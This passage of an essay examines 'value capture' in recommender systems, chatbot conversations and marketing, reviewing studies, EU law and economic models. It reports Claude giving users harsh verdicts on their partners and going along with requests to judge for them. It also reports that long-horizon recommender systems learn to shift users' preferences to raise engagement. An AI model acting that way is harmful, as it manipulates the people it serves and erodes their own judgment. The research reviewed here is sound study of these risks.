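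In wholesale capture, there would be no gap between what users say they want and what they do. Hannah would say that she wants to see the most shared posts, and she would click on them. If a platform closed this gap, it might be serving its users better, or its users might have come to want what it shows them.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce social desirability bias by asking interview participants to design a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or an activist, so that nobody had to defend their own habits. The participants' feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random selections of the same posts did. Participants most often appealed to balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. But people may want others to have a more wholesome feed than they want for themselves, and the participants were still explaining their choices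 aloud to a researcher.

A better design would be to observe Hannah in several situations where the explanations predict different behavior. The table also includes wholesale capture for comparison.

| Explanation | She answers anonymously | She picks next week's feed in advance | She looks back on an evening of scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Still prefers careful reporting | Picks careful reporting | Regrets the moon-landing post |
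| Social desirability | Admits that reporting bores her | Picks the exciting posts | Enjoyed it |
| Mistake about sources | Still prefers careful reporting | Picks the moon-landing site, thinking it is careful | Is satisfied until she learns about the site |
| Application capture | Still says she wants to be informed | Picks the most shared posts | Feels informed if she saw what everyone shared |
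| Wholesale capture | Says she wants the most shared posts | Picks the most shared posts | Is pleased if she saw what everyone shared |

Choosing in advance is useful because temptation is weaker when it is further off in time. If Hannah is weak-willed, she may be glad to have her feed fixed for the week, as some people are glad not to have biscuits in the house. But her choice must have real consequences, or she could pick the careful feed just to look good.

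A mistake and application capture are the hardest cases to tell apart, because in both, Hannah sincerely says she wants to be informed and reads the wrong things. The researchers could tell her that a widely shared story was false. If she had made a mistake, she should become warier of the source. If the share count had captured her, she might accept the correction but go back to the most shared posts the next day. The researchers could then hide share counts from a random half of the participants for a few months and ask everyone how they decide whether they are well informed. This would also test persistence.

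People may also have no settled preference to reveal or state. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that someone might feel liberal on some days and something else on others, and another thought that many users lack strong preferences. A half-formed value still meets Nguyen's first condition, but a change in such a person's values would be hard to detect with a survey, since her answers would have varied anyway.

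### Whether readers' tastes became harder to change

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, searched Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 for signs that recommender systems had made people's preferences harder to change. The study's premise is that a company can predict its customers more easily, and so earn more from them, if their tastes stay the same.

Rystrøm used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure proposed by Rakova and Chowdhury in 2019. It is meant to capture how much effort it takes a user to signal a change of taste. For each reader and each category, such as thrillers, the calculation adds up the reader's ratings, giving more weight to books that fit the category well. A running average of these scores, plus or minus two standard deviations, gives the reader's usual range. Readers count as having changed their preference if their score rises above the range and later falls below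 it. The barrier is the sum of their scores in between. A reader who loves thrillers has a low barrier if they rate a few more and then drop them, and a high barrier if they take far longer to do so.

Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years, after allowing for how many books people rated. This estimate came from 50,626 users, a large sample but only about 0.3% of the 15 million people in the data. The analysis left out anyone with 20 ratings or fewer, so it provides little evidence about people who buy a book now and then and never review it.

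The sample has a worse problem for the question of capture, because the measure exists only for people who changed their preferences. If Amazon had fixed a reader's taste so firmly that she never left thrillers, she would not be in the analysis. Rising barriers among those who did change therefore don't show whether more or fewer people are getting stuck.

Rystrøm also had only people's public ratings, with no record of what Amazon recommended to them or what they browsed, and did not compare Amazon with a bookseller that didn't personalise. Amazon grew enormously over those 20 years, and the people who used it and their reasons for rating books may have changed too. Rystrøm accepts that the results are not a "smoking gun" for manipulation. Even a perfect version of the study would measure tastes in books, and a woman who reads only thrillers for 20 years may simply like them, without having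 adopted anyone else's standard.

### A chatbot's account of one's values

Chatbots can give people an explicit description of their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how people react to one. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which behaved like a curious friend and was not instructed to ask about values. They talked about jobs, films and laundry. Each person also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as achievement and tradition. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on that person's behalf, using only the chats.

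The model gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two random answers would be within one point of each other about 44% of the time. In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 participants preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the one based on the model's. Thirteen participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

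Participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, and some began to doubt their own answers. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because he had never brought the subject up. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, in which people trust a machine's answer over their own judgment. The model's inference was poor, since people rarely chat about things they take for granted.

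Others had better reasons to reconsider. One participant realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another had said she cared a lot about nature, but after the model gave that value a low score, she admitted that she did little for nature. The score usefully prompted her to reflect, much as Hao's feed did in Brown's example. Some participants rejected the model's reasoning outright, like the man who laughed when it cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth.

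The man who doubted his answer about security changed how he described his values by accepting, unaltered, the model's score for him on a standardised questionnaire. That resembles a small step towards wholesale capture. But he changed his mind during an interview, with the chart in front of him. The study does not show that the new description guided any decision, such as how he votes, or that he still believed it a week later. The participants were also a small group, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, who had agreed to spend two hours discussing a model's description of them.

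### Verdicts in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations has a much larger sample and includes people who weren't thinking about research. The researchers rated each conversation for "value judgment distortion potential", meaning the risk that a user who hands moral judgments to the chatbot ends up with judgments that don't reflect her own values. They rated a conversation "none" if Claude helped the user clarify what she valued and offered several perspectives, and "moderate" if she regularly asked for verdicts, such as whether she was a good person. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about one conversation in 70 was rated mild, one in 210 moderate and one in 2,100 severe.

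Anthropic's example of such a distortion is a person thinking of leaving her job. After talking to Claude, she gives more weight to titles and pay than to the creative fulfilment she actually cares about. If she then judged every job by its title, this would be a clear case of value capture.

Most of the cases the researchers saw were less clear-cut. In the severe cases about relationships, users repeatedly asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Almost all the users in conversations with moderate or severe potential were asking for a verdict, and they rarely objected to the one they got. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. This fits the point that value capture doesn't need a manipulator. But a user can accept a harsh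 verdict on her boyfriend, and come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that he doesn't give her what she wants from love, without changing what she wants.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted values got a higher share of positive ratings than average, but those with signs that the distortion had actually happened got a share well below average. This looks like evidence that people come to regret it when a chatbot changes their values.

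However, the result depends heavily on how the researchers identified those cases. One of the main signs was regret, and people who express regret in a conversation are likely to rate it badly. If a user had happily adopted a new standard, the researchers would have counted her thumbs up as satisfaction with an ordinary conversation. False beliefs are easier to detect without regret, because users sometimes say they have acted on them. People who had adopted false beliefs from Claude still rated those conversations favourably, and someone with a captured value might well do the same.

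A measure of whether a judgment fits what the user really values also has trouble detecting capture in principle, because wholesale capture changes what she values. If a user took all her ideas of success from a chatbot, every later judgment she made about her career would fit those ideas.

Anthropic says that interviews with users, analysis across many sessions and randomised trials would help. To detect capture in a randomised trial, researchers could ask people like Owen how they can tell whether a friendship is going well, then give only half of them a chatbot to talk to about their friends. The researchers would ask again a year later, some months after removing the chatbot. They would also need to ask about particular friends, such as whether Owen still lets in the widowed neighbour who drops by unannounced.

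## What follows for recommender systems

A video site that wants people to watch more can show them what they already like, or it can change what they like to something easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that designers create an incentive to change users' tastes when they reward a system for engagement over a long period. Changing tastes can increase engagement because the site may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with one strong taste may click more than people who mildly like several things. This can happen without anyone planning it, since training favours whatever sequence of recommendations led to the most engagement, including sequences that worked by changing the user.

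Recommender systems have traditionally chosen each item for the immediate response it would get. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to increase its total reward over many steps. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for long-term engagement and retention that Pinterest now uses in several parts of its service. Some of them reward the system when people start using the site for things beyond their established interests. This may well be good for those people, but it also rewards the system for changing their interests.

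### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Suppose a site shows Martin either cookery lessons or celebrity quarrels in each session. At first he watches for 10 minutes when it shows lessons and 5 when it shows quarrels. After two sessions of quarrels he is hooked, and from then on he watches quarrels for 18 minutes and lessons for 3.

A system that maximizes watch time in the current session shows the viewer lessons every time, because he watches lessons for 10 minutes and, at first, quarrels for only 5. Over ten sessions he watches for 100 minutes. A system that plans ten sessions ahead shows him quarrels from the start. He watches for 5 minutes in each of the first two sessions and 18 minutes in each of the next eight, for a total of 154 minutes. Over three sessions, quarrels would produce 28 minutes of watch time and lessons 30, but over four sessions quarrels would produce 46 and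 lessons 40.

Carroll and colleagues want designers to detect such a plan before it affects any real user. A platform records what it shows people and what they pick, but it can't observe their preferences. So the method assumes a rule for how people choose, roughly that they are more likely to pick what they like more, and trains a model to infer the preferences that best explain each person's choices. Designers can then simulate the new system. The model estimates what Martin likes now, the new system offers him something, and the model predicts his choice. The designers add that choice to his simulated record and repeat the process many times to forecast his tastes under a system he has never used.

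The designers also need a baseline to compare the forecast with. This could be the preferences people started with or those they would have developed if the site had shown them items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. The penalised system then scores each plan by the engagement it would get from the user with the preferences the plan would give him, with his initial preferences, and with those he would have developed under random recommendations. The example of Martin assumes that a random mix of clips would have left his tastes unchanged.

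| Plan for ten sessions | Minutes he watches | Minutes by his original tastes | Minutes by his tastes after a random mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only lessons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Only quarrels | 154 | 50 | 50 | 254 |

The long-horizon system ranks the plans only by the first column of minutes and picks quarrels, while the penalised system ranks them by the total and picks lessons. The penalised system would still pick quarrels if Martin got so hooked that he watched them for 25 minutes a session, because the quarrels plan would then have the highest score, 310. Designers could give the baselines more weight, but they would have to decide how much.

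Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The long-horizon system scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one and 5.28 for a penalised long-horizon one. The order reversed when they scored the same recommendations by the users' original preferences. The penalised system scored 6.21, the short-sighted one 1.99 and the unpenalised long-horizon one −0.08, so users of the unpenalised long-horizon system ended up with content that would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty still worked when the system trained only on the model's predictions about users.

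This is early work. The penalised system did best on the combined score it was trained to increase, so the result shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain by shifting preferences. They say that real settings may differ, and that nobody had yet measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice.

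Even a perfect version would do little about value capture, because a preference shift like Martin's isn't value capture. Owen's reliance on likes is value capture, but it might hardly affect which posts he looks at, so a system that tracked his viewing preferences could find no shift.

### Later work on changing preferences

Much of the later work has been theoretical. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of preference change into those that borrow from existing theories of opinion and those that learn from data, and puts the 2022 method in the second group. In the main follow-up, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist.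 The system loses 100 points for the first one it shows him and gains 100 for each later one. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Martin's case meets that condition, with 18 minutes against 10. Making systems short-sighted isn't a reliable solution either. Clickbait gets the next click but loses users' trust in the site, so a short-sighted system will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

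"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives and finds flaws in all of them, including the 2022 natural-shifts baseline, which relies on the preferences people would have developed without the system. Its counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. Left alone, he would go on wanting it and never start. A system that served those natural preferences would push him into poetry and change him into someone who regrets it. The most cautious of the eight objectives allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Often, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

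### Welcome changes and meta-preferences

If the labels in Martin's example are swapped, he starts out watching quarrels for 10 minutes and lessons for 5, but after two sessions of lessons he discovers that he loves cooking and watches lessons for 18. The arithmetic is the same, so the penalised system keeps showing him quarrels. Most people would think this does him a disservice.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the 2022 method because some users like the way a recommender changes them, and finding what caused a change doesn't show whether the user welcomed it. They propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, similar to Frankfurt's second-order desires. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film but wish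 he didn't, while one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because he feels he is missing out. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may be happy to learn from a teacher but not from an advertisement.

A system could predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask her permission before making it, much as film ratings warn people about what they are about to see. It could also show her what it has inferred, for instance that she loves musicals from the 1970s, and let her say whether that is right.

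This would help Owen, since a site's designers could stop showing him likes if they knew about his regret. But it has the same limit as Brown's argument about feeds, because Denise would permit more of the same. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that what counts as a person's idealised preferences depends on her meta-preferences, since people differ over whether their calm or their passionate preferences are the true ones. So a designer can't easily overrule Denise by appealing to what she would want on reflection.

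Meta-preferences can change too, though Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could aim to change people's meta-preferences and so get permission for everything else. For example, a system that needs Martin's consent to show him quarrels benefits from making him more willing to consent.

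Nguyen's definition could also apply at this level. If the site gave each user a "mindful viewing" score out of 100, based on the share of educational clips they watched, Martin might come to want whatever tastes would get him to 80, including a taste for documentaries that bore him. He would then have adopted a ready-made standard for what he ought to like. If asked whether he approved of his tastes, he would only judge them by the score. A more informative test would be to give him a fortnight without the score and with a different mix of clips, then ask which arrangement he would rather have.

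### Ranking by values the user chooses

A more direct approach is to ask people which values they want their feeds to reflect. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for X. It uses a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

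The language model GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. For each value, the user sets a slider between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each rating by its slider setting and adds up the results to score the post. Suppose Owen sets caring to 1, reputation to −1 and the rest to 0. A post about nursing a sick father that rates 5 for caring and 0 for reputation scores 5. A post about winning a prize that rates 1 for caring and 6 for reputation scores −5 and drops down the feed. On 4,562 posts that people had also rated, the model's ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 points for individual human raters.

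In the first test, 141 people compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% when the feed was ranked by caring but 47.1% when it was ranked by avoiding upsetting other people. In the second test, 250 people set the sliders themselves and recognised the result 63.4% of the time. Those who moved one slider did better (72.6%) than those who moved more (61.5%).

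The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders ended up with feeds whose order was almost uncorrelated with X's (average rank correlation 0.06), so the sliders make a real difference. But each test lasted a single session and measured whether people could recognise their feeds. The tests don't show whether anyone would enjoy such a feed for a year or live better for having it.

The sliders also express values in a ready-made form, like the metrics that Nguyen worries about. Owen can decide how much caring he wants, but the list defines caring as devotion to the people one cares about, and GPT-4o labels the posts that show it. His old friends show they care mostly by insulting each other, and he can't ask for that kind of caring. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concede that any fixed list may miss values that belong to a particular culture or community, and suggest letting communities supply their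 own. Stray and colleagues drew on a workshop for another list. Almost all the participants lived in the United States, so Stray and colleagues added African and feminist traditions to compensate.

A ready-made list of values does not capture anyone's values by itself, however. If Owen sets the sliders, finds the feed a bit too sentimental after a week and turns caring down to 0.5, he is using them as a controlled proxy. The danger is that he comes to think of his friendships in terms of the 19 labels, or feels that he is a caring person because his feed is full of caring posts. The list is safest when users treat it as open to dispute, as value federalism would too. A designer could help by letting users rewrite the definitions and add their own values, though this would make feeds harder to compare.

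### Consent and tailoring in user controls

A control supports consent if it lets people accept or refuse what a platform offers, and tailoring if it lets them change the goal itself after living with it. Many controls support only consent, and few people use them. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a report on a workshop with industry participants, most platforms say that less than 10% of people use ranking controls other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had left the algorithmic feed.

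Hiding like counts is the control most relevant to Owen. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which the workshop report takes from a court case, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they were shown by default, and 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The default matters, but about two thirds of people turned the counts back on, so inertia doesn't fully explain why people see them. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. These figures don't measure whether people stopped judging their pictures by likes. Hiding the count removes a ready-made standard and leaves room for tailoring, but Owen still has to decide for himself what makes a good photograph.

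In June 2026 Instagram extended Your Algorithm, a feature that lets people choose the topics that interest them, based on their activity in the app, to its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). People can't use it to see more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month Instagram was testing more ways to reach the feature, but Hutchinson thought the tests still ignored some of users' biggest requests (2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). *SteerEval* (2026) suggests that people should be able to understand how to steer a recommender and make the changes they want without much effort. Choosing topics is easy enough, but someone in Owen's position, who joined a network to keep up with old friends, can't use the feature to see more of their posts.

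Plain language gives people more room to say what they want. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) lets users type a request such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives", and adds each item's predicted fit with the request to its ordinary score. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with this system and eight with filters for genre and decade alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing what they wanted at 6.2 with typed requests and 3.2 with filters alone, and their satisfaction with the films at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked about the same share of films as interesting in both cases. One woman kept her request vague because she didn't want exactly what she asked for.

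Typed requests support tailoring better than sliders do, since people can describe a value in their own words and reword it when the results disappoint them. The researchers gave the request almost all the weight, but a platform could keep the text box and give the request almost none. Stray and colleagues warn that controls with no effect can make users more satisfied, and that users may fail to notice controls with a large effect. A platform that wanted to support tailoring would therefore have to show people what their request had changed.

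Some people will go further and build a whole feed. In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested a system for the social network Bluesky in which users describe what they want, choose where the posts come from, edit the rules for including them, and decide how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. The fifteen people who tried it over several weeks found new material and felt more in control, but it took more effort than they were used to. Of the systems here, this one comes closest to tailoring, because people could use a feed for a while and then revise it. But it may suit only people who would volunteer to build a feed, and El Malki and colleagues see promise in combining such feeds with ordinary ones.

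Other tools prompt people to think before they scroll. OneSec makes them wait and breathe before an app opens. MyTime lets them schedule their use of different apps, and it cut the time they spent on apps they considered a poor use of time by 21%. Locus has them choose a purpose for the session, such as learning or socialising, and reflect on how they used it. A delay encourages reflection beforehand, but that may not be enough, since Ruth had reflected a lot before she bought her step counter. Asking people afterwards whether the session gave them what they came for would do more for tailoring, because they would answer from experience.

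Prompts can also have effects that their designers don't expect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a campaign meant for social good changed what people did on a platform. The recommender learned from their new behaviour, adjusted their feeds, and made the platform more engaging after the campaign ended. A week-long test of a prompt could miss this later effect.

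Periodic review would draw on experience more directly. An app could let every target or streak lapse after three months unless the user renewed it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recommend letting people revisit their value settings whenever they choose, but someone whose values a metric has captured may never see a reason to. Asking again isn't enough either, because a person whose preferences a system has locked in may just repeat them, as Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. A useful review would show the user something new. For example, it might show Owen last year's photographs without their likes and ask which he would hang on his wall.

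Leaving should also be easy, since people can use a proxy safely only if they can drop it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that, under some conditions, people would be happier cutting back on recommended content as their opinions drift than keeping fixed habits, even though they see less. To do this, they have to notice the drift. Companies also lose by making it easy to leave. El Malki and colleagues report that a long-running group of Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and that feeds closer to chronological order cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A platform could at least let people pause for a month without losing their contacts, photographs or streak.

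### The Digital Services Act

European Union law already requires some of this. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies to online platforms except those run by small firms. These platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the content is ranked.

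Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option, such as a chronological feed, that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour.

These rules mostly support consent and exit. Knowing that replies count for five times as much as likes may help someone decide whether to use a feed, but it doesn't give them a say in what counts. Article 38 doesn't make the unprofiled feed the default, and the figures on like counts suggest how much defaults matter. Neither article restricts visible scores. A feed that put the country's most liked posts first would need no profile of Owen, so it could satisfy Article 38 while making likes more important to him.

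An unprofiled feed gives people something to compare their usual feed with. If Denise tried a chronological feed for a month, she might notice how few of her friends are buying houses.

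## What follows for marketing

Economists disagreed about whether companies satisfy people's wants or create them long before anyone could aim an advertisement at a single person. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that rich societies increasingly create the wants they satisfy. He was attacking the idea that producing more goods must be important because people want them so much. He imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, and who therefore has good reason to look for them. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might do better to have fewer demons than to find more shirts.

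Galbraith describes two ways in which production creates wants. One is emulation, as when a family buys a new car and the neighbours start to want one. The other is advertising, whose central function, he says, is to create new wants. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so Galbraith thinks a want that depends on an expensive campaign can't be very urgent. He concludes that people who consume more aren't necessarily better off, because they may have more wants to satisfy.

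Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion. He says people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not original to him. If a want were unimportant because it was learned, literature would be worthless, and so would teachers' efforts to give their pupils a taste for it.

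Hayek also accuses Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to make people want its product, but so do its rivals, and Hayek thinks the example of other consumers influences people much more than any one producer does. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine what people want.

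Hayek seems right that a want can be worth having wherever it came from. Nguyen, who learned to love jazz from a friend, would agree. But Hayek's reply works less well for the standards people use to judge how they are doing. A shopper can choose freely among forty brands of handbag and still take it for granted that a successful woman owns an expensive one. No company need have planned this. Each advertises its own bag, and the campaigns all repeat the same idea of success. Value capture can happen in a competitive market as long as the idea is definite enough and she lives by it without adapting it.

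### Whether advertising overrides autonomy

Philosophers later took up the dispute in terms of autonomy. In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) defended advertisers, including those who use puffery (exaggerated or suggestive claims). One of his examples is a Revlon advertisement that offered a colour called Pongo Peach as an "adventure in paradise". He asks whether such advertising gives buyers desires that are irrational or not their own, makes their choices unfree, or lets the advertiser control them.

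He answers the first question with Frankfurt's test. A commercial for Grecian Formula 16, which promises to make his beard look younger, may cause him to want to be young again, but the desire is his own if he accepts it. He thinks people accept most of the desires that advertising gives them, since they often buy the same product again without regret. He counts a desire as rational if it rests on relevant information, and someone who buys Pongo Peach to feel adventurous may well get the feeling. He considers a choice free if the buyer can give reasons that justify it in her own mind. He denies that advertisers usually control anyone, because they appeal to basic desires that people already have, such as those for youth or power.

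In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp (1987) replies on all four points. He objects to persuasive advertising, which links a product to unconscious desires or repeats its name until people remember it. He doesn't think an advertisement that tells people about a clothes sale threatens their autonomy. A man may say he bought a hair product to look young, when the real reason is that the advertisement tied it to his unconscious desire for power. Crisp argues that the man never really made a decision, because he couldn't offer that to himself as a good reason. Most people also don't want to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, so they would disown the desire if they knew how they got it. Repeat purchases don't count against this, because successful manipulation would produce them too.

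Much of Crisp's case depends on how advertisements affect the unconscious, and he supports it mainly with imagined buyers. If a woman knows why a perfume advertisement shows a yacht, and buys the perfume partly because of it, his main objection does not apply.

Denise is in much the same position. She wants holidays that other people envy, and she would say so if asked. She accepts the desire and can give her reason for acting on it, so she does well on Arrington's tests. Crisp has little to object to either, since she isn't hiding her reason from herself. But each article contains a remark that fits her. Arrington agrees in a note that advertisers control their customers to the extent that they intentionally mould basic desires. Crisp asks near the end whether advertisers impose a distorted system of values in which people measure success by how much they consume, but he treats this as a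 secondary question.

The main question for value capture is whether a person's standard of success is their own. This is harder to answer than whether an advertisement tricked someone into buying make-up, because a standard of success may take years to form and may affect hundreds of purchases. Even if Denise's ambitions are her own, each advertisement that confirms them gives her a little less reason to find out whether they suit her.

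### A model of saving, spending and ruin

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, who think that many consumers are subject to value capture, try to work out the financial consequences. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana use a standard economic model in which a consumer starts each month with some assets, spends part of them and receives an income:

next month's assets = return × (assets − spending) + income

She can't borrow, so she can never spend more than she has. Spending gives her utility, the economists' term for satisfaction, and each extra dollar adds less of it than the last. She also values utility next month somewhat less than utility now. She chooses the spending plan with the highest expected total. Ruin means her assets fall to zero or below after a finite number of months.

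Theorem 2 concerns impulse buying. The consumer has to cover her basic needs each month, and anything she spends beyond that counts as impulsive. Suppose she earns $2,000 a month on average, her basic needs cost $2,100 on average, and she has $3,000 in savings that earn no interest. She can expect to lose $100 a month, so her expected savings run out by month 30.

The theorem also limits her chance of being lucky. Let Y be her average income and B her average basic costs, and suppose that income never strays from its average by more than ε, nor costs by more than δ. Once the number of months T is greater than twice her savings divided by B − Y, the probability that she still has money is at most

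exp(−(B − Y)² × T / (8 × (δ + ε)²))

If income and costs both stay within $100 of their averages and vary independently from month to month, this comes to about 2.4% after ten years.

So far she hasn't bought anything on impulse. If she also spent $200 a month in flash sales, her savings would last about 10 months instead of 30, but the theorem holds without them. Its proof counts only the basic costs and assumes that they exceed her income on average. Anyone in that position will almost certainly run out of money, however clear she is about her values.

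Theorem 4 makes the opposite assumption. The consumer sets money aside for a fixed list of expenses, which may include some regular treats, and her income covers the list every month. As long as she values next month more than half as much as this one, her best plan avoids ruin. For any plan in which she spends everything by a certain month, the proof constructs a better one in which she keeps enough to pay for the list forever. A woman with $1,900 of fixed expenses and an income that never falls below $2,000 would therefore be safe. She could have the same values as the woman who goes broke and differ from her only by $200 in monthly costs.

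Values never change in the model, because the utility function, which represents what the consumer wants, stays the same from the first month to the last. Suppose two women each spend $300 a month on clothes they don't need. One buys on impulse and regrets it, while the other has come to judge herself by her wardrobe. Their accounts look the same in the model, although only the second woman could be a case of value capture. To represent her case, the utility function would have to change after she saw the advertisements, perhaps so that she cared how her spending compared with her neighbours'. The model measures the cost of being locked into spending, which is worth knowing whatever caused it, but it can't show that anyone's values have been captured.

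Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana also simulated 50,000 consumers over 100 months to illustrate the theory. Almost everyone in the low-income group was ruined in the first month. The group's income averaged $1,899 a month and its expenses $2,850, so these consumers would have run out of money eventually. But consumers in the main simulation start with $141,140, and if the low-income group did too, a shortfall of $951 a month would have taken over twelve years to use it up. Their immediate ruin seems to come from a different assumption, that people on low incomes value next month only half as much as this one. Most high earners also went broke fairly quickly, although their income exceeded their expenses by an average of almost $1,800 a month. This is hard to reconcile with Theorem 4 unless their expenses varied a great deal.

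### Reflection, budgets and rules

Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana advise consumers to learn how algorithmic marketing works, reflect on what they need, budget for essentials first, and treat recommendations as suggestions. Theorem 4 is their formal case for budgeting. Budgeting is good advice for someone who earns enough and wastes the rest, but the woman whose basic needs cost $2,100 could track every cent and still expect to run out of money by month 30. A budget can also serve a captured value as well as any other, and Denise probably budgets carefully for her house deposit.

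Learning how a flash sale works may help a shopper resist the next one. It would do less for Denise, who could take a course on advertising, agree with all of it, and still want the same holidays. She would learn more by asking which of last year's purchases she still enjoys. Treating recommendations as suggestions comes closest to tailoring, because it leaves people to discover what suits them. Still, a shopper can turn down every handbag a site recommends and keep looking for a more impressive one.

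Several of Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana's proposals for governments concern work. They cite a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2014 that would have required employers to give two weeks' notice of schedule changes. They also restate a theorem that, in some cases, a worker who knows her income several weeks ahead gets more utility from it, and that the advantage grows with each extra week of notice. Such rules would help households plan their spending without affecting what anyone wants to buy. Two other suggestions are more relevant to marketing: a delay before people can opt in to Buy Now, Pay Later schemes, and alerts that show how small costs add up. They admit that education campaigns have to contend with low engagement and information fatigue, and that consumers' agency was already limited before companies used algorithms.

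### What disclosure, delay and bans can reach

Whether a rule helps depends on what the marketing does to the buyer. Some practices deceive people, like a countdown timer that restarts for every visitor. Others exploit impulse without deceiving anyone, like a genuine flash sale or a "buy now" button inside a social media app. Marketing can also supply a standard of success. For example, a jeweller might advertise that an engagement ring should cost two months' salary. That standard is explicit and easy to apply, but it doesn't take the particular couple into account.

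| What the practice does | Disclosure | Cooling-off period | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives, as with a false timer or a hidden payment to a reviewer | Helps if it supplies the missing fact | Helps if the buyer learns the truth in time | Works well, because a regulator can check the facts |
| Exploits impulse, as with a flash sale or instant credit | Helps a little | Often works, because the urge passes | Can work for particular features, at some cost in convenience |
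| Supplies a standard, as with the ring rule or a customer ranking | Seldom helps | Seldom helps | Can remove a score, but hardly an idea |

Everybody who sees the ring advertisement knows that the jeweller wants to sell rings, so they would learn nothing new from a label. A man who adopts the rule may save up for half a year, and another fortnight to think about it probably won't change his mind. A ban would be hard to write because the jeweller hasn't made a false claim about the ring, and a law against linking products with love or success would cover a large share of all advertising. It would also invite Hayek's accusation against Galbraith, that he was trying to justify coercing people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

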